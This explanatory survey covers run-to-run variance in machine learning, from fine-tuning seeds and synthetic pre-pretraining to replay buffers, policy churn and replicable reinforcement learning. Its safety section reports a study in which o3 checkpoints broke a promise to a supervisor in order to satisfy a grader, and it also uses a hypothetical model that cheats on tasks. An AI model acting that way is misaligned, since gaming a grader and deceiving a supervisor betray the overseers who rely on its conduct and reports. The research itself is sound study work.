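Fine-tuning, a shorter stage of training that adapts a pretrained model, takes less compute to repeat than pretraining. *LODESTAR* (2026), which uses reinforcement learning to improve how a fixed language model answers questions from retrieved documents, reports three runs that differ only in the seed used to build the training data. Their F1 scores, which measure answer quality from 0 to 1, were 0.534, 0.528 and 0.539, a standard deviation of 0.0054. Repeating one run with the same seed changed the score by 0.0010, because parallel computation and sampling are not exactly repeatable. That difference corresponds to a standard deviation of about 0.0007, so changing the data affected the score far more than rerunning the same program, although one repeat is very little evidence.

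Changing only the seed can also change a model's score. *Thinking in a Low-Resource Language* (2026) describes fine-tuning runs with the same text and settings but different seeds for the initial weights and data order. The training recipes had been compared as if a repeated run would give the same score. The paper puts the variation between runs at about twice the error researchers usually quote, which comes from the limited number of test items.

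In *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) study whether a model does what it believes its grader, the automated process that scores its answers during training, rewards, even when the user or the developer wants something else. They fine-tune two copies of a model on thousands of invented documents that describe opposite grader preferences, such as for one style of Python code or the other, and compare how the copies behave. They also resampled the documents.

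Each result comes from one fine-tuning run per setting, so one setting was repeated five times to measure the variation between runs. The repeats used gpt-oss-20b, an open-weight OpenAI model, with a new sample of documents each time. The share of programs in the tracked style ranged from 82% to 88% partway through training and from 82% to 86% at the end.

The samples came from a pool about 20% larger than one sample, so any two of them shared 81% to 84% of their documents. Højmark and colleagues therefore call the spread a lower bound. For a learner that averages its examples, the variance between samples with this much overlap is about a sixth of the variance between independent samples, so the standard deviation would be about 2.4 times too small.

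Each run was tested on 200 to 245 programs. A rate of 84% measured on 220 programs has a standard deviation of about 2.5 points from test noise, so five models with identical true rates would typically span about 6 points. The measured ranges were 6 and 4 points, so they show no sign of variation from training, though a true spread of a point or two could go unnoticed. The differences Højmark and colleagues report elsewhere are typically 30 to 60 points, far larger than this noise. They ran the check on only one setting, with an earlier version of their recipe.

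### Identical set-ups with opposite results

A method can appear to work in one run and fail in the next. *Instability of LLM Pre-Pretraining* (Riazhskykh, Luu and Bojar, 2026) tested a claim that language models learn more efficiently if they first train briefly on an artificial language of matching brackets. An earlier study had reported, from one run, that a billion-parameter model needed 33% fewer training tokens with this method.

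Riazhskykh and colleagues trained models on six European languages, with three seeds for every set-up. They measured how many tokens earlier or later a model reached the same validation loss as a model trained without the brackets. They report 48 set-ups for their smallest models, each combining a natural language, a bracket language and one of two tokenizers (programs that split text into tokens). The last column shows the results expected if the brackets had no effect and each run were equally likely to reach that loss earlier or later.

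| Result over three seeds | Set-ups | Expected by chance |
|---|---|---|
| All three runs gained | 20 | 6 |
| Some gained and some lost | 22 | 36 |
| All three runs lost | 6 | 6 |

Consistent gains are more common than expected by chance, so the brackets probably help in some settings. One bracket language with one tokenizer gave a gain in all three runs for all six natural languages. But in almost half the set-ups, a researcher with one run could have concluded either that the brackets help or that they don't. The 48 results are also not independent, because several bracket languages are compared with the same baseline runs, and one baseline that scores low by chance can make them all look good.

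The measure may add to the instability, because the loss falls slowly late in training and a small difference in loss then corresponds to a large number of tokens. If the loss falls by 0.001 for every million tokens, a chance difference of 0.01 between two runs looks like 10 million tokens gained or lost.

Yamaguchi, Inaba and colleagues (2026), in *Synthetic Pre-Pretraining Survives Scale, but Not as a Grammatical Prior*, found that the benefit of synthetic pre-pretraining persists in models with up to 7 billion parameters. Average benchmark scores rose by at least 0.6 points in nine of twelve combinations of model size and training text. They repeated one setting with three seeds and ran every other configuration once. Their error bars show variation between checkpoints of the same run, not between runs. The best evidence for a general effect is that separate runs in different settings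 mostly agree. They also used batches 16 times larger than those of Riazhskykh and colleagues, which makes each update less random and may make the result more stable.

### Variance between answers from one trained model

Some studies of language models use the word "variance" for something that involves no retraining. Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*, a study from Anthropic's fellowship programme, asked whether advanced models fail by consistently doing the wrong thing or by behaving erratically. They define incoherence as

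$$\text{incoherence} = \frac{\text{variance}}{\text{squared bias} + \text{variance}},$$

which is 0 if a model always makes the same mistake and 1 if its mistakes are entirely random. Their main results concern models that were among the strongest in summer 2025, including Claude Sonnet 4 and o3-mini. The variance is between repeated attempts by one trained model at the same task. Incoherence rose as models reasoned for longer or took more actions. Larger models were more coherent on easy tasks but not on hard ones.

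In one experiment, Hägele and colleagues trained small transformers of several sizes to imitate an optimisation algorithm step by step, and found that bias fell much faster than variance as model size increased. Changing the size changes the training procedure, so this comparison does not measure how much the results of one procedure vary from run to run.

The difference affects how to interpret the bias. Suppose a training procedure produces two kinds of model equally often. On a certain task, the first kind cheats 90% of the time and the second 10% of the time, and the target is never to cheat. Scoring a cheat as 1 and an honest attempt as 0 gives the following values.

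| | Squared bias | Variance between attempts | Incoherence |
|---|---|---|---|
| First model alone | 0.81 | 0.09 | 0.10 |
| Second model alone | 0.01 | 0.09 | 0.90 |

Someone who tested only the first model would call the cheating systematic, and someone who tested only the second would call it occasional. The average cheating rate over both kinds of run is 50%, so the procedure's squared bias is 0.25. The variance between attempts is still 0.09, and the variance between runs is 0.16. The average squared bias of a single model is 0.25 + 0.16 = 0.41. A bias measured on one model therefore includes effects specific to its training run.

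### Whether a safety test applies to the next run

Run-to-run variance matters when people apply the result of a safety test to a different model, such as the next version, a retrained copy or a similar model from another company. It also matters for general claims about what a kind of training does. It does not affect the result of a test on the exact weights that a company releases.

*Path dependence in ML inductive biases*, a 2022 essay, sets out the arguments over how much the details of training affect the final model. A large effect is plausible if features learned early remove the pressure to learn alternatives, or if a network can settle into one of several stable ways of representing its task. A small effect is plausible if training replaces early solutions with better ones, or if only one good solution exists and every run eventually finds it.

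Strong and weak dependence each have an advantage for safety. If dependence is strong, a property that testers find halfway through training will probably persist, and early corrections may last, but another company that changes small details could get a very different model. If dependence is weak, similar runs should give similar models, but changes late in training could invalidate a test done halfway through. The essay leaves open whether consistency over time must trade off against consistency between runs.

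One reader replied to the essay that induction heads form at about the same point in training across many model sizes, which suggests weak path dependence. Another cited work on "ossification", in which earlier training makes a network harder to change later, which suggests the opposite. A third doubted that there is one answer for all of machine learning, because some training procedures depend on the path and others may not. That reader added that showing two models behave alike on essentially all inputs is much harder than finding one difference.

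The PolyPythias runs support the third view, since the answer depends on what the researcher measures. Benchmark scores and the timing of learning were similar across most seeds, but answers to individual questions often differed, and two runs failed. These models are small and had no reinforcement learning or safety training. Safety tests often present unusual situations, where runs may differ more. In Jordan's ImageNet networks, for example, true accuracy varied between seeds more than seven times as much on sketches as on ordinary photographs.

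For their main result, Højmark and colleagues tested checkpoints of OpenAI's o3 model from a reinforcement-learning run without safety training, on a task that a model could finish only by breaking a promise to a supervisor. A late checkpoint broke the promise 87% of the time after fine-tuning on documents that said the grader rewards finishing the task, and 9% of the time after documents that said the grader rewards honesty. For an early checkpoint, the rates were 40% and 24%. This is strong evidence that sensitivity to the grader grew during that run. But as Højmark and colleagues acknowledge, it was a single run of one model family. Their five repeated fine-tunings check the measuring method but don't show how a second reinforcement-learning run would have turned out.

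Ruling out rare bad runs would take many repetitions, as certifying stability does. To show with 95% confidence that fewer than one run in 20 develops a dangerous tendency, a developer would need 59 runs, none of which develops it. Repeating only the fine-tuning would be much cheaper, but the runs would all start from the same pretrained weights, so a problem that depends on the pretraining run could appear in all of them or in none.

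## Value networks trained from replay buffers

In the cases so far, the training data existed before training started. In reinforcement learning, a program called an agent collects its own data by acting in an environment, such as a video game, and learns from the rewards it receives. What the agent has already learned affects the examples it trains on next, so changing the random seed also changes the training data.

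One common agent, the deep Q-network (DQN), trains a value network. For a state $s$ of the game and an action $a$, the network's output $Q(s,a)$ predicts the total future reward, with later rewards counting for less. The agent usually takes the greedy action, the one with the highest predicted value, and occasionally a random one. It stores each step as a transition, made up of the state, the action, the reward $r$ and the next state $s'$. The replay buffer holds the most recent transitions, typically a million, and new transitions overwrite the oldest. After every four steps, the network trains on 32 transitions drawn at random from the buffer, which moves $Q(s,a)$ towards the target

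$$r + \gamma \max_{a'} \bar Q(s',a').$$

Here $\gamma$ is a discount slightly below 1, and $\bar Q$ is an older copy of the network, called the target network. The labels therefore depend partly on the network's own predictions.

### Two kinds of variance over buffers

The earlier definition of data variance assumes that the training set is drawn independently from a fixed distribution and that the seed has no influence on it. A replay buffer meets neither condition. Its contents change during training, neighbouring transitions are similar, and the seed affects which states the agent visits. It is impossible to change an agent's seed and keep its buffer fixed, because the new seed would change how the agent fills the buffer.

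Two narrower definitions of variance still work. Resampling variance is the spread between value networks trained on random samples of one stored buffer. Regeneration variance is the spread between complete runs, in which the agent starts again with a new seed and new random events in the environment. Complete runs are independent, so two are still enough for an unbiased estimate of regeneration variance.

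The two can differ greatly. Suppose an agent plays two slot machines. Machine A always pays 0.5, and machine B pays 0 or 1 with equal probability. The agent tries each machine once, plays whichever paid more 98 more times, and estimates each machine's value by its average payment.

In half of all runs, the first play of B gives a reward of 0 and the agent never plays B again. The buffer then contains one play of B, and every resample that includes it gives an estimate of 0. In the other half, the buffer contains 99 plays of B and the resampling variance is about 0.0025, so the average resampling variance across all runs is about 0.00125. The regeneration variance is about 0.065, roughly 50 times larger, because half the runs estimate 0 and the other half about 0.5. The average estimate is 0.25, half the true value, so the agent's choices also cause bias.

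Correlation between neighbouring transitions adds to the regeneration variance too. Di Castro Shashua, Mannor and Di Castro (2022), in *Analysis of Stochastic Processes through Replay Buffers*, analysed a buffer of the latest $N$ values of a random process whose statistics do not change over time. If $C(d)$ is the covariance between values $d$ steps apart, two random batches from the same buffer have covariance

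$$\frac{1}{N^2}\sum_{d=-N+1}^{N-1}(N-|d|)\,C(d),$$

whatever the batch size. This is also the variance of the average over the whole buffer, so drawing more batches cannot remove it. If each value has variance 1 and $C(d) = 0.99^{|d|}$, a buffer of a million values gives 0.0002, the variance of an average of about 5,000 independent examples. In practice the statistics do change, because the agent's policy, its rule for choosing actions, changes as it learns.

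### Bootstrapped DQN

*Deep Exploration via Bootstrapped DQN* (Osband, Blundell and colleagues, 2016) uses the spread between value estimates to guide exploration. The network has shared lower layers and ten separate output sections, called heads, each with its own target network. For each episode (one play of the game), each head trains on the data with probability $p$, and the buffer records which heads may use them. At the start of each episode, the agent picks a head at random and follows its greedy actions until the episode ends.

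The heads tend to disagree about actions the agent has rarely tried, so it tries different things in those situations. Following one head for a whole episode also lets the agent carry out a long plan, which it could seldom do by taking occasional random actions. Osband and colleagues tested this on chains of $N$ states, where the best reward requires moving right at every step. Methods that explore without planning ahead need at least $99 + 2^{N-11}$ episodes on average, or more than 500,000 for 30 states. Bootstrapped DQN's learning time rose only gradually with chain length. Across 49 Atari games, it reached human-level scores 30% faster on average than DQN, with similar peak scores.

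The probability $p$ made little difference on Atari, even at $p = 1$, where all heads train on the same data. Osband and colleagues therefore used $p = 1$, since smaller values need more training steps. The spread between heads then contains no resampling variance. It comes from the heads' different initial weights, and their separate target networks can amplify the differences. Osband and colleagues also point out that Atari games are deterministic, so the transitions contain no noise that could vary between samples. In a small regression task with noisy labels, they found that giving the networks different data was essential for useful uncertainty estimates.

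All ten heads learn from the same buffer whatever the value of $p$, so their spread does not measure how much the result would change with a newly generated buffer.

### Learning from another agent's buffer

If a second network learns from an agent's buffer without ever acting, its seed doesn't affect the data, so the earlier definitions apply to it again. Ostrovski, Castro and Dabney trained pairs of active and passive networks on 57 Atari games in *The Difficulty of Passive Learning in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2021). The two networks in each pair had the same architecture and trained on the same batches in the same order, but they had different initial weights and only the active network chose actions.

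The passive network usually played much worse. After 100 million steps, the two networks chose different greedy actions in more than 75% of states on average. Jiang and colleagues' image classifiers disagreed on 31% of images when only their initial weights differed. The two figures are only roughly comparable, because several actions can be equally good in a game, but the passive network's low scores show that many of the differences in action mattered.

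Ostrovski and colleagues tested several explanations for the gap. Giving the passive network the active network's targets closed only a small part of it, although both networks then trained on identical inputs and labels. In another test, they copied a well-trained agent, froze the original, and continued training the copy on data that the original generated. The copy started with the same weights, but its performance collapsed in all but the easiest games. Its performance also collapsed when it was trained to predict the rewards actually received, which is ordinary supervised regression.

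They attribute the failure to rare actions. The buffer contains mostly the active agent's preferred actions, so training only weakly constrains the predicted values of the others. If the passive network overestimates the value of a rare action, it takes that action during testing and may reach states that the buffer hardly covers. An active agent makes similar mistakes, but it then receives the low reward and stores it in the buffer. When 10% to 20% of the passive network's training data came from its own play, the gap shrank substantially, and at 50% it disappeared.

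Training several networks on one saved buffer is a poor way to estimate how much an agent's results vary across seeds, because those networks cannot collect new data that would correct their errors.

### Policy churn

Small changes in predicted values can change many of the chosen actions. Suppose two actions have true values of 1.00 and 0.95, and a network estimates each with an independent, normally distributed error of standard deviation 0.05. The prediction variance is only 0.0025, but the worse action gets the higher estimate in 24% of runs, and two runs rank the actions differently 36% of the time.

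*The Phenomenon of Policy Churn* (Schaul, Barreto and colleagues, 2022) measured such changes within a single run. It compared a network's greedy actions before and after one update, on states from its replay buffer, in 15 Atari games with three seeds each. The greedy action changed in about 9% of states per update for a DQN variant, which used only 32 transitions per update, and in about 6% for R2D2, a larger agent with a memory. When Schaul and colleagues asked more than 50 practitioners how many updates it would take to change the action in 10% of states, the median answer was 1,000.

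Churn was still about 5% per update late in training, after scores had stopped improving. Differences between two finished agents therefore depend partly on when each one stopped training, since one more update would have changed some of their actions.

Neither fixing the data distribution nor replacing the moving targets with observed rewards reduced the churn much, but switching from a deep network to a linear model reduced it sharply. Schaul and colleagues conclude that churn needs both noisy updates and a nonlinear network, in which each update can affect every state. By comparison, a digit classifier trained on MNIST changed its label for the average image only about ten times during training. *Improving Deep Reinforcement Learning by Reducing the Chain Effect* (2024) adds that changes in values and changes in policy reinforce each other.

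Churn can also be useful, because an agent whose preferences keep changing tries many actions. In many games, the DQN variant learned well without any random actions. When Schaul and colleagues removed the random actions and also made the agent act with its rarely updated target network, performance often collapsed.

### Buffer size and sampling

A larger buffer contains more varied transitions but also older ones, from policies the agent no longer follows. *Revisiting Fundamentals of Experience Replay* (Fedus, Ramachandran et al., 2020) increased the capacity from 1 million to 10 million transitions. Scores improved by 0.1% for DQN and by 28.7% for Rainbow, which adds several refinements to DQN. The refinement responsible for Rainbow's improvement was the $n$-step return, a target that adds up the actual rewards of the next $n$ steps before using the network's prediction. This target has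 higher variance than a one-step target because it includes more random events.

Fedus and colleagues suggest that a large buffer offsets this variance. A buffer's size does not affect the noise from drawing batches out of a fixed buffer, but a small buffer's contents can shift sharply when the policy changes. To test the idea, they made the game less random by switching off "sticky actions", which randomly repeat the agent's previous action. A larger buffer then helped less but still helped, so variance explains only part of the effect. They measured scores, not the variance between runs.

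Sampling from the buffer adds another source of randomness. If the buffer holds a million transitions and the agent draws 32 every four steps, it draws each one eight times on average before overwriting it. With independent draws, the count has a standard deviation of about 2.8, and about 340 of every million transitions are never drawn. In *Experience Replay with Random Reshuffling*, Fujita (2025) instead shuffles the buffer positions and uses each one once before shuffling again. In a simulation with a buffer of 20 transitions, some were drawn more than ten times with independent draws, but none more than six times with reshuffling.

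Fujita then trained two agents, DQN and C51, on ten Atari games with ten seeds each. C51 predicts a distribution of future rewards. Reshuffling raised the average score in nine games for DQN and eight for C51. But the standard deviation of C51's scores between seeds was higher with reshuffling in seven of the ten games, rising from 225 to 645 in Frostbite. With only ten seeds, this is weak evidence of an increase, but the results don't suggest that more even sampling makes whole runs more alike.

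### Measuring variation between agents

Standard deviations can mislead here because reinforcement learning scores often form two clusters, runs that learned the task and runs that barely started learning it. *Measuring the Reliability of Reinforcement Learning Algorithms* (Chan, Fishman and colleagues, 2019) recommends two measures across training runs: the interquartile range, which is the distance between the 25th and 75th percentiles of the scores, and the conditional value at risk, which is the average score of the worst runs, such as the worst 10%. If nine of ten runs score 100 and one scores 0, the interquartile range is 0, and only the conditional value at risk shows the failure.

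Chan and colleagues also measure fluctuations within a run and differences between repeated plays by one fixed policy. The agents with the best median scores were not always the most reliable. Chan and colleagues suggest fixing some sources of randomness to separate their effects, but fixing the environment's random numbers does not fix the data, because an agent with different initial weights soon takes a different action and sees different states.

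### Why the supervised bounds fail

Supervised stability bounds assume that replacing one training example leaves the others unchanged. Hardt and colleagues' proof of uniform stability relies on two runs using the same example at almost every step. But changing one transition in an agent's history changes the network's weights and soon the agent's actions, so the two runs may end up with replay buffers that have little in common.

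The Efron–Stein inequality requires independent examples, and transitions are not independent. The inequality does apply to the independent random numbers used in a run, but a single early number can affect everything that follows. In the slot-machine example, B's first payment causes 98% of the variance in B's estimated value, and playing longer would not reduce its effect.

The equality between the generalisation gap and on-average stability also fails. Its proof swaps a training example with a new one from the same distribution, whereas a trained agent meets states that depend on its own final policy. Bounds for value networks therefore include a factor for this mismatch. Santos, Carvalho and colleagues (2021), in *The Impact of Data Distribution on Q-learning with Function Approximation*, review bounds of the form $C\mathcal F + \mathcal E$. Here $\mathcal F$ measures how well the model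 can represent the values, $\mathcal E$ is the error from limited data and training, and $C$ is the "concentrability coefficient". In its simplest version,

$$C = \max_{s,a,s'} \frac{p(s' \mid s,a)}{\mu(s')},$$

where $p(s'\mid s,a)$ is the probability that action $a$ in state $s$ leads to $s'$, and $\mu(s')$ is the share of the training data at $s'$. If an action leads to a state half the time and that state makes up 0.1% of the data, $C$ is at least 500. If the data never include the state, $C$ is infinite and the bound is useless.

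Some of the supervised theory still holds for replay data, in a weaker form. The environment's response to an action follows the same probabilities regardless of how the agent chose it. *Provably Efficient Concave Utility Reinforcement Learning with Linear Function Approximation* (2026) uses this fact to apply the usual averaging arguments to replay data. These arguments work for any function fixed in advance, but not directly for one fitted to the data. The proof therefore fixes a set of representative functions before the agent collects any data, and uses them to bound the error of the fitted ones.

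### Replicable reinforcement learning

Recent theoretical work studies a stronger property than low variance. An algorithm is $\rho$-replicable if two runs with the same seed but independent data give exactly the same output with probability at least $1-\rho$. For an output between 0 and 1, this limits the sum of the data variance and the data-seed interaction variance to $\rho/2$. Like the Efron–Stein bound, it does not limit the variance from the seed alone.

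The usual method rounds estimates to a grid whose position depends on the shared seed. If two runs estimate a number as 0.42 and 0.43 and the grid spacing is 0.1, they round to different values with probability $0.01/0.1 = 10\%$. Rounding moves each estimate by at most 0.05. *Replicable Reinforcement Learning with Linear Function Approximation* (Eaton, Hussing and colleagues, 2025) applies this to the weights of ridge regression. The ridge penalty guarantees a single best solution, which keeps the weights from different datasets close together. The paper proves the first replicability guarantees for environments in which rewards and transition probabilities are linear in known features. In experiments, its methods also made the policies of neural networks more consistent, using far fewer samples than the theory requires.

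For an environment with $S$ states and $A$ actions, the best earlier replicable algorithm with exploration needed on the order of $S^7A^7$ samples. Hopkins, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *From Generative to Episodic*, reduced this to about $S^2A$ for short episodes. Their agent may explore differently in each run, as long as the resulting list of important, reachable states is the same. The algorithm gets this list by averaging and rounding the results of ordinary exploration. The number of samples grows as $1/\rho^2$, where $\rho$ is the permitted failure rate. Hopkins, Liu and colleagues also prove that replicable learning needs more samples than ordinary reinforcement learning when there are many more states than actions.

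Other definitions differ in what must match between runs. *Replicable Constrained Bandits* (2026), which studies repeated choices between options with unknown rewards and costs, requires two runs to follow the same strategy in every round. *List Replicable Reinforcement Learning* (2025) allows runs to differ as long as their results almost always come from a short list. These guarantees cover small or linear problems, and none applies to a deep value network trained from a replay buffer.
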